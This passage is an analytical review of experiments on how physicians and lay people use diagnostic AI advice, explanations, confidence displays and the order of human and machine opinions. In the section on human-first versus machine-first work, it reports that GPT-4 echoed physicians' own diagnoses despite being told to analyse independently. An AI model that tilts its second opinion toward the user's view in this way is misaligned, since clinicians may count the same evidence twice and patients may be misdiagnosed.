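A simpler kind of explanation marks the abnormality on the image. In a 2022 American experiment, 220 physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest X-rays with advice presented as coming from an AI tool. The researchers had prepared the advice themselves, making it right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the tool had found the two similar.

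| Explanation | Physicians correct when the advice was right | Physicians correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the suspicious area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw boxes were clearly more accurate when the advice was right. They were slightly less accurate when it was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. They also spent less time on the advice and were quicker to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this reliance without verification, which would explain why the boxes saved time without making wrong advice easier to catch.

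Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose one format adds G points of accuracy when the advice is right and costs L points when it is wrong. By the same algebra as for the treatment threshold, the format is better overall if the advice is right more often than

L / (L + G)

For the boxes, this is 2.5 / (2.5 + 7.5), or 25%. No hospital would buy a tool that was right so rarely, so boxes look like the better format. But every physician in this experiment saw an explanation with the advice, so the experiment cannot show that either format was better than a diagnosis alone.

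The experiment also varied the displayed confidence level. When the advice was correct, boxes helped the physicians who were not radiologists only at high confidence, and helped the radiologists only at low confidence. This is hard to interpret because the boxes were also drawn more tightly at high confidence. Perhaps a tight box shows a non-specialist where to look, while a radiologist has already seen an obvious abnormality and needs help only with the subtle ones.

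In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube and colleagues, 2023), physicians each reviewed eight cases with a suggested diagnosis. The researchers varied whether marks on the X-ray showed where the condition was, and whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human radiologist. Accuracy was highest with marked X-rays and the AI label, and physicians who were not radiologists gained most. But all of the advice was correct, so accuracy could also have risen if the marks had merely made physicians more likely to follow any advice.

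### Naming the features of a melanoma

Dermatologists distinguish melanomas from harmless moles by recognised features, and a diagnostic system can name those features as well as mark where they are. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested such a system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Dermatologists were more confident in their own diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations with its diagnoses than when it gave diagnoses alone, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

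A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a small gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed the same 16 images twice, first with plain AI advice and then with explanations. Their average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

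The gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The phase with explanations also always came second, so some or all of the gain could come from seeing the images again. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex, which suggests that at least some of them were trying to check the system.

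Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), in *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy in breast cancer*, gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations and found that the extra detail did not always improve trust or accuracy. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of written reasons. In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' experience each diagnosed 20 published cases, for 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

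The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The plain version gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential version listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The step-by-step version gave one diagnosis and explained how the findings led to it.

| GPT-4's advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no help (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
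|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential of five | 65% (first choice), 80% (anywhere on the list) | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step version produced a significant gain. It was also 7.2 points better than the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points better than the differential. But it is hard to attribute the gain to the explanations alone. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, so the radiologists in that group received better advice, as the second column shows.

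GPT-4's step-by-step version was right on one more case than the plain version and on three more than the differential's first choice. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time. If they could never have solved a case that GPT-4 got wrong, each additional correct answer would have raised their accuracy on the 20 cases by roughly 4.5 points. Better advice could therefore explain up to 4.5 points of the step-by-step version's 7.2-point lead over the plain version, and all of its 9.7-point lead over the differential. The true shares are probably smaller, because the radiologists would have solved some of those cases without correct advice.

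Spitzer and colleagues tested in two ways whether step-by-step reasons helped radiologists once GPT-4's accuracy was taken into account, and the results differed. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists given step-by-step reasons had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis as those given only GPT-4's diagnosis. The second test used only the cases on which all three versions of GPT-4's output were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, radiologists were correct 95.8% of the time with the differential, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without help. The differences between formats were smaller than across all cases, step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant effect, and radiologists did slightly better with the differential.

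The researchers object that this second check leaves out the cases in which GPT-4's help made the most difference. It does, but those are also the cases in which the groups received different advice. The result also weakens after adjusting for the radiologists' backgrounds, with the step-by-step group's lead over the plain and differential groups no longer significant at the usual level. The format probably had some effect, but a good part of the 12.2 points probably came from better diagnoses by GPT-4.

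### Did the radiologists check the reasons?

Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasons worked by helping radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures on how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (its first choice, when it gave a differential) do not fit this very well.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Plain | Differential | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
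| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of assessments when given step-by-step reasons, and in 30.6% when given a plain diagnosis and wrong reasons. If the longer reasoning had exposed GPT-4's mistakes, the first figure should have been lower. The clearest advantage of the step-by-step version was that radiologists accepted more of its correct diagnoses, even when the reasons contained errors. These results are uncertain because each figure covers only a handful of cases and the versions were wrong about different patients. But they suggest that radiologists were persuaded by the detailed reasoning more than they checked it.

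The differential did badly on this measure. Radiologists often adopted its first diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong, although the screen also showed four alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so physicians stop looking for other diagnoses. They cite older research in which people shown diagrams of possible faults underestimated how much was missing, and did so more when the diagram named more options.

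A 59-year-old woman had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, and tumours in her liver and spine. The step-by-step version correctly named the cause, a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The differential put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma. A wrong answer that is this close to the truth and fits most of the findings would tempt a good radiologist.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it advised. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, and the researchers think a differential diagnosis could suit them better, because following the model's first choice does less harm when that choice is usually right.

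### Lay people and written reasons

Much of the evidence on who benefits from explanations comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They did this once with and once without help from an AI system that was right about 10 of the 12.

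All participants saw the system's diagnosis and confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons in plain language. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and then GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote the reasons for it. These reasons could describe the photograph, but they did not show how the classifier had reached its answer.

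The system raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Shown with the diagnosis and confidence | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each step down the table increases both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. Written reasons produced the best overall result only because the system was usually right. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, they therefore improve overall accuracy only if the system is right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation counts every mistake equally, though missing a melanoma is far worse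 than worrying about a harmless mole.

Three dermatologists rated all the explanations, and the quality of the written ones made surprisingly little difference. When the system was right, people gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. Zewe adds in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the system was wrong, written explanations also weakened the relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy.

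In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V then wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, a recognised warning sign. The statement was plausible, but someone who had not compared many moles could not judge whether the asymmetry was great enough to matter.

### Physicians and the same kind of reasons

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, without patient histories, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin, and the rest showed one of 30 other conditions. On average, the AI system was correct on 79% of the photographs.

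The system's help raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. The gain was largest, at 25.8 points, when the system gave only a diagnosis and its confidence, and smallest, at 17.7, when it gave written reasons. Clinicians did best on average without an explanation, as Zewe reports, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that the difference of 8.1 points is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of written reasons runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so the experiment is compatible with written reasons making physicians much less accurate or slightly more accurate.

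When the system was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice because they check it against what they know. They may be right, but accuracy is a poor measure of that resistance here. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, fewer than the 21 that the lay people lost. A physician who replaced his own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis would have scored the same, though the change might have led to a different wrong treatment.

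The physicians also often didn't use correct advice. Their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, even though the system was right 79% of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, up from 16%, so many of them seem to have kept their own first choice and listed the system's suggestion below it. That caution is sensible if the system is unreliable. But it doesn't show that they could tell right advice from wrong, because they may have been slow to accept either.

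The best evidence for real resistance is a comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the system more than the physicians did. However, one of the measures is flawed. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got every photograph wrong that the system got wrong. A physician with an 11.5% chance of getting each photograph right would get all two or three of these wrong about three-quarters of the time without seeing the system's advice, so the label partly measures lack of skill. This may also be why deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice, a result that Xu, Hu and colleagues interpret as showing that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

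Written reasons did strengthen the relation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. The advantage remained when the system was wrong, while the other kinds of display made the relation worse. Reading an argument may have made physicians think harder about whether they agreed with it. A correlation reflects discrimination (whether confidence is higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones) more than calibration, so physicians could still have been far too confident overall. But a physician who is less sure of a wrong diagnosis is more likely to call a dermatologist, even if the diagnosis itself has not improved.

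### Seeing the reasons first

Xu, Hu and colleagues also had half of the participants make a diagnosis before seeing the system's, while the other half saw the system's first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Among both lay people and physicians, final accuracy was about the same in either order.

The share of deferential participants was higher when the system gave its diagnosis first. Among lay people it rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians it rose most, by 19 points, when the system gave written reasons. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in physicians' defences, and Xu and others on the project recommend asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the system's.

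The recommendation is reasonable, but this result is thin support for it. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 for each. A rise of 19 points is therefore three or four people, on a measure that also picks up lack of skill. (The next section covers larger experiments on the order of human and machine opinions.)

### Why the experiments disagree

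The studies disagree partly because they included different amounts of wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues included none. In the chest X-ray experiment with boxes, a quarter of the advice was wrong, and lay people judging moles received wrong advice on a sixth of the photographs. Any explanation that increases trust will look good when all the advice is right, and less good as errors become more frequent. An overall average is therefore a poor guide for a hospital whose system has a different error rate. If a study reports separate results for right and wrong advice, the hospital can weight them by its own system's error rate.

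A physician who is not a radiologist may be unable to find a small pneumonia on an X-ray, so a mark showing where it is can help them a great deal, while a radiologist has less to gain. But the same lack of expertise makes it harder to notice when a mark is wrong and surrounds a normal blood vessel. This would explain why non-specialists gained most from explanations of correct advice, and why lay people lost most when the written reasons were wrong.

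The effect of an explanation also depends on whether the reader can check it quickly. A dermatologist can check the edge of a lesion for the feature the system named. But to use the heat map of the biased pneumonia model, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay over bone, realise that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and infer that the model had learned something else. A physician can quickly verify that the man with indigestion had a positive blood test, but cannot quickly verify the test's likelihood ratio of 8 unless the system gives a source.

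Physicians may not check an explanation even when they can. A box on an X-ray is about as easy to check as an explanation can be, yet physicians who received wrong advice with a box were right less than a quarter of the time, even though they had looked at the X-ray before the advice appeared. The radiologists who accepted correct diagnoses with faulty step-by-step reasons were also able to judge those reasons. They may have noticed the faults and rightly accepted the diagnoses anyway. The experiment recorded only their diagnoses, so it cannot rule this out.

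The experiments modestly support explanations that point specialists to something visible. The gains over the same advice without an explanation are mostly a few points, and the larger gain in radiology is partly due to better advice. None of the experiments shows convincingly that an explanation helps physicians reject a wrong diagnosis, which is usually why people ask for one.

### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

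Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. Of the explanation formats they saw, the physicians rated a box on the image combined with a written report highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Wagner and Schlippe also showed the physicians false diagnoses, and half of the physicians trusted these diagnoses.

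Preferences also differ between groups. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a study with clinical scenarios, reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that describe causes and mechanisms, but that the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This is useful for explaining a decision to a patient, but it does not show that either kind of explanation makes anyone more accurate.

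In studies that measured both, physicians' ratings of explanations often did not match the effect on their accuracy. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by almost 10 points depending on which kind they received. Boxes on chest X-rays made physicians more accurate than typical examples did when the advice was right, but physicians who saw the boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful or feel surer of their diagnoses. The explanations in the 2024 melanoma system raised dermatologists' trust and confidence without significantly improving their accuracy. A hospital that chose between these systems based on its physicians' preferences could easily have missed the better format in radiology and paid for an explanation in dermatology that mainly made physicians feel surer.

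## Stated confidence, wrong advice and the order of human and machine opinions

Explanations did little to help physicians reject wrong diagnoses, so researchers have also tried showing physicians how confident the system is, warning them about particular answers, and asking for their own diagnosis before showing them the system's. Average accuracy is a poor test of these methods because it doesn't distinguish between following wrong advice and rejecting right advice.

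### How accuracy can rise while dangerous mistakes increase

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a system tells a physician whether each of 100 patients has a certain disease, and it is right about 80 of them. The physician responds like this (the counts are invented):

| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
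|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 64 | 16 |
| Advice wrong | 6 | 14 |

There are only two possible answers, so a physician who rejects wrong advice is right. This physician follows right advice for 64 patients and rejects wrong advice for 14, and is therefore right about 64 + 14 = 78. The hospital then makes the advice more prominent on the screen. The physician now follows right advice for 76 patients, follows wrong advice for 14 and rejects wrong advice for 6, and is right about 76 + 6 = 82.

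Accuracy has risen by 4 points, but the physician accepts more than twice as many wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer means missing a heart attack, which does 4 units of harm, and rejecting a right one leads to a needless test, which does 1 unit, total harm has risen from 40 units to 60.

The physician might have made some of the 14 mistakes alone. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. To measure it, researchers have to compare physicians' decisions with and without the advice, and some trials do not include that comparison.

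### Showing the system's confidence

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images unaided, then four more sets of ten with an AI system. The system gave only a diagnosis for the first of these four sets and also showed its probabilities for the other three. It was right about 81% of the time. The researchers counted any confidence below 90% as low.

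Clinicians trusted low-confidence diagnoses a little less than diagnoses shown without a probability, agreed with them less often, and took longer over them. High confidence did not significantly change trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract says it substantially increased trust.

The paper also reports that high confidence made clinicians less accurate, which it attributes to over-reliance, but this finding may come from a misprint. Its table lists a 1.5-point fall in accuracy at high confidence as significant and an 8.7-point fall at low confidence as far from significant. For both to be true, the larger figure would have to be about 30 times as uncertain as the smaller one, whereas the high- and low-confidence figures for trust, agreement and time are almost equally uncertain. The mismatch would disappear if the two significance values had been accidentally swapped. In that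 case, the significant fall was at low confidence, perhaps only because those images were harder. A better experiment would show different clinicians different confidence levels for the same image.

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested whether physicians could judge an AI system's reliability for themselves. Twenty physicians in Japan read the histories of 20 real patients, whom a program had questioned on a tablet. Each history came with the program's list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of them also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

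| | Physician thought it was on the list | Physician thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 87 | 13 |
| Correct diagnosis not on the list | 64 | 36 |

When these physicians doubted a list, they were right 73% of the time, and when they trusted one, they were right 58% of the time. Their doubts were somewhat informative, but they doubted only a quarter of the lists when they should have doubted half. Having to answer the question did not improve their diagnoses. They were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the physicians who did not have to answer it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

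Physicians who judged a list correctly also diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for those who misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues treat good judgement of the list as a contributor to accuracy, but diagnosing the patient correctly could instead make the list easier to judge, since a physician who recognises appendicitis only has to check whether the list includes it.

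The question also gave physicians no new information about the diagnostic AI. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that a second AI system could indicate when to rely on the first.

### Planted errors and a traffic light

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how much wrong AI advice harms the diagnostic reasoning of physicians who have learned about its dangers. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

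| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, where the leading diagnosis was correct about 29 percentage points less often. The course clearly did not make physicians immune to the errors. It may have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group.

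The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that these physicians would have done better alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a similar trial in Pakistan, suggests that they might have done worse. Physicians there scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% with a language model. The comparison is rough, because the cases in that trial were probably harder or the marking stricter. But a score of 73.3% with half of the advice wrong is so far above 42.6% that the advice may have helped physicians overall, while also causing mistakes they would not have made alone.

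Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models from other developers. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

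This is the best evidence so far that a displayed number can protect physicians from bad advice. The number, which was not ChatGPT's own confidence, was closer to a second opinion, and it gave physicians information they could not have got by thinking harder about ChatGPT's answer. The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure.

The benefit would probably be smaller with a system that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark wrong recommendations. If only one in ten is wrong, that share falls to 47%, and physicians who reject every recommendation with a red light will reject slightly more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

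### Comparing the patient's X-ray with confirmed cases

A display can also give physicians something to check for themselves. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) displayed the AI system's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of the suggested disease. The "two factors" are that the system has to find suitable examples and the physician has to agree that the patient's X-ray resembles them.

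Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 X-rays and chose from 14 possible diagnoses. Each physician read three X-rays with each type of help in the table. The researchers selected X-rays so that the AI system was right about two-thirds of them. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Help | Physicians correct when the AI was right | Physicians correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
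|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper reports 70% as the overall accuracy for confirmed examples, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI system diagnosed correctly. On those X-rays, the advantage over the diagnosis alone is about 5 points and could easily be due to chance.

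The examples were also meant to help physicians notice a mismatch when the system was wrong, but there is no sign that the examples helped. Wrong advice did not lower accuracy, and Solomon and colleagues take this to mean that physicians fall back on their own expertise. However, the physicians' accuracy without help was too low to show whether they resisted the advice, as it was for the primary care physicians who judged skin photographs.

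The most promising result came from physicians who had low confidence in their answer. They were right about 30% of the time with examples, compared with about 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. Radiologists also seemed to benefit more than other physicians. These groups were small, so a larger experiment would have to confirm both findings.

### Why GPT-4 outscored the physicians who used it

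A physician who relied perfectly on an AI system would do at least as well as the system. In most trials, physicians using AI do worse than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

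One likely reason is that the researchers used GPT-4 better than the physicians did. They gave it each full case and all the questions, with instructions they had refined through repeated testing. The physicians received no training and could use the model as much or as little as they liked. All 22 physicians with surviving transcripts used it at least once, but asking one narrow question will not produce the kind of answer that scored 92%. Physicians who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, while the others gained nothing. This fits the explanation, though neither result was statistically significant.

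The scoring probably also contributed to GPT-4's lead. The final diagnosis was worth 2 points, while the findings for and against three possible diagnoses were worth up to 12. A model fills in every box at length, but a physician with ten minutes per case may not write down why the third diagnosis is unlikely. Much of the lead may therefore reflect more complete answers rather than better diagnoses. The lead is also uncertain because it comes from only three attempts at each case. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage over physicians with conventional resources runs from 2 to 30 points.

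The physicians may also have rejected correct suggestions from GPT-4. This explanation is popular, but the published scores do not show how often physicians followed right and wrong advice, so they cannot confirm it or rule it out.

Goh's group found a clearer benefit in a second trial, published in 2025, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources. Management advice may have been easier to use than diagnostic advice because physicians can add a suggested test or precaution to a plan without giving anything up, but usually have to abandon their own diagnosis to accept a new one. The scoring also rewarded such additions.

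### Certified software that saved time

Commercial software made for physicians does not necessarily solve these problems. Prof. Valmed, a language model system, has carried the European Union's CE mark since March 2025, so its makers can sell it for medical use. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested it in the ALLIANCE trial, published in 2026. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases of rare inflammatory diseases.

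| | With Prof. Valmed | With the usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among three | 49.2% | 39.2% |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant. Both groups had first diagnosed the cases without help and were right about 22% or 23% of the time, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Looking something up therefore helped, and the software was as good as the usual resources and more than twice as fast, which benefits a busy physician.

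Prof. Valmed working alone also put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, the same rate as the physicians who used it. This would be expected if many of them copied its answer, and the researchers reported signs of substantial over-reliance. The physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so they became more overconfident. But confidence also rose in the other group, and the two groups did not differ significantly, so consulting almost any source may have this effect.

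The time saved may also partly explain why accuracy did not improve. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial by some of the same researchers. Medical students who used a language model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without it, and were more accurate than both those students and the model alone. The two trials had different participants and software, so the extra time may not explain the higher accuracy. Still, to be more accurate than the model, people must keep its good answers and correct some of its bad ones, which is hard to do in a minute and a half.

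### Human first or machine first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve on Goh's result by changing how physicians and GPT-4 worked together. They used the same six cases and scoring as Goh's diagnosis trial, and instructed GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the physician's. GPT-4 produced a table listing each diagnosis, whether the physician, the model or both had proposed it, and brief comments on the evidence for and against it. The physician could then discuss the case with the model before giving a final answer.

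The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to two groups. The 27 physicians in the "AI first" group pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before forming their own. The 43 in the "AI second" group wrote their answers using conventional resources, pasted them into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' answers before using AI ("AI second" group) | 75% |
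| Final answers, AI second | 82% |
| Final answers, AI first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Both groups scored clearly higher with AI than physicians did without it. The "AI second" group could have improved partly by looking at the case again, but that cannot explain the "AI first" group's lead, because that group consisted of different physicians.

Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the gain, since physicians with ordinary GPT-4 had scored only 76% in Goh's trial. The table of agreements and differences may have contributed less, because it was optional in the "AI first" group, which did at least as well as the "AI second" group, and the system failed to show it in 10% of "AI second" cases. A simpler change could explain much of the gain. Every physician had instructions to paste the whole case into the model, so nearly all of them received a full analysis. They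 were also more used to AI, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This seems to contradict the advice from Xu, Hu and colleagues' project that physicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the system's, but GPT-4 was right more often than the physicians on these cases, so its strong influence helped them. The order may matter more when the advice is wrong, and a trial that combined Everett's two orders with Qazi's planted errors could test that.

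Some answers got worse even with good advice. In the "AI second" group, after physicians consulted the model, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The model was also less independent when it went second, even though the researchers had told it to ignore the physician's answers in its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% of the time when it went first. Language models tend to agree with their users, and here the model's second opinion partly repeated the physician's. A physician who takes this agreement as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. Developers could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and adding the physician's answers only for the comparison.

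### Writing down a hunch

A hunch can be part of such a comparison only if the physician writes it down. Suppose the physician who sees the man with indigestion has a bad feeling about him, and the system displays a 10% probability of acute coronary syndrome. Without a written record, the feeling may fade once the physician sees the number, and nobody will know that the two disagreed. Writing "about 20%, and I can't say why" beforehand would leave the physician with a recorded disagreement to explain.

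The physician can then ask whether the worry comes from something missing from the system's input, such as the man's grey colour, or only from facts the system has already used. Sometimes the physician will find no reason for the hunch, but a blood test may still be worthwhile.

Everett's trial did not test this use. Its physicians worked from written cases, so they could not notice how a patient looked, and an unexplained worry would have earned no points. The system's comparison table also gives no credit for a hunch, because it assesses each diagnosis by the evidence for and against it. A form designed for hunches would let physicians enter a probability or a level of worry, with reasons optional. It should also withhold that entry from the model until the model has finished its own analysis, because otherwise the model's output may simply match the physician's opinion.

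If physicians wrote down their hunches, they would also get the feedback they usually lack. After enough patients, a hospital could calculate the likelihood ratio of a physician's worries, as researchers did for the Flemish doctors, and the physician would learn how well those worries predict illness.

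## Whether a machine should have to explain more than a physician does

A physician who wrote "about 20%, and I can't say why" about the man with indigestion could still order the blood test, and few colleagues would object. Many of those colleagues would refuse to use a program that displayed 20% without a reason. Medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands, such as lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed to stabilise mood for more than half a century. Critics of explanation requirements see a double standard in demanding reasons from software when a hunch or a drug only has to work.

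In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between two surgeons. An AI surgeon cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works, and a human surgeon can explain but cures 80%. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. It is hard to say yes, but Hinton specified both cure rates, and a real hospital may not have the equivalent figures for its diagnostic software. People often ask for reasons because they lack those figures.

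Medicine also accepts hunches less freely than the charge implies. Physicians mostly use them as a reason to investigate further, through a second examination, a test or a referral. Even then, some specialists have rejected referrals that family doctors based on a gut feeling. A surgeon could not defend removing part of a lung on a hunch alone.

### Testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested accuracy matters more than explanation. People expect experts to justify their decisions the way a structural engineer can, by using the loads and materials to show why a bridge will stand. Engineers can do this because they understand almost all the causes involved. Physicians understand far fewer, so in medicine the evidence that something works is often stronger than the theory of why it works.

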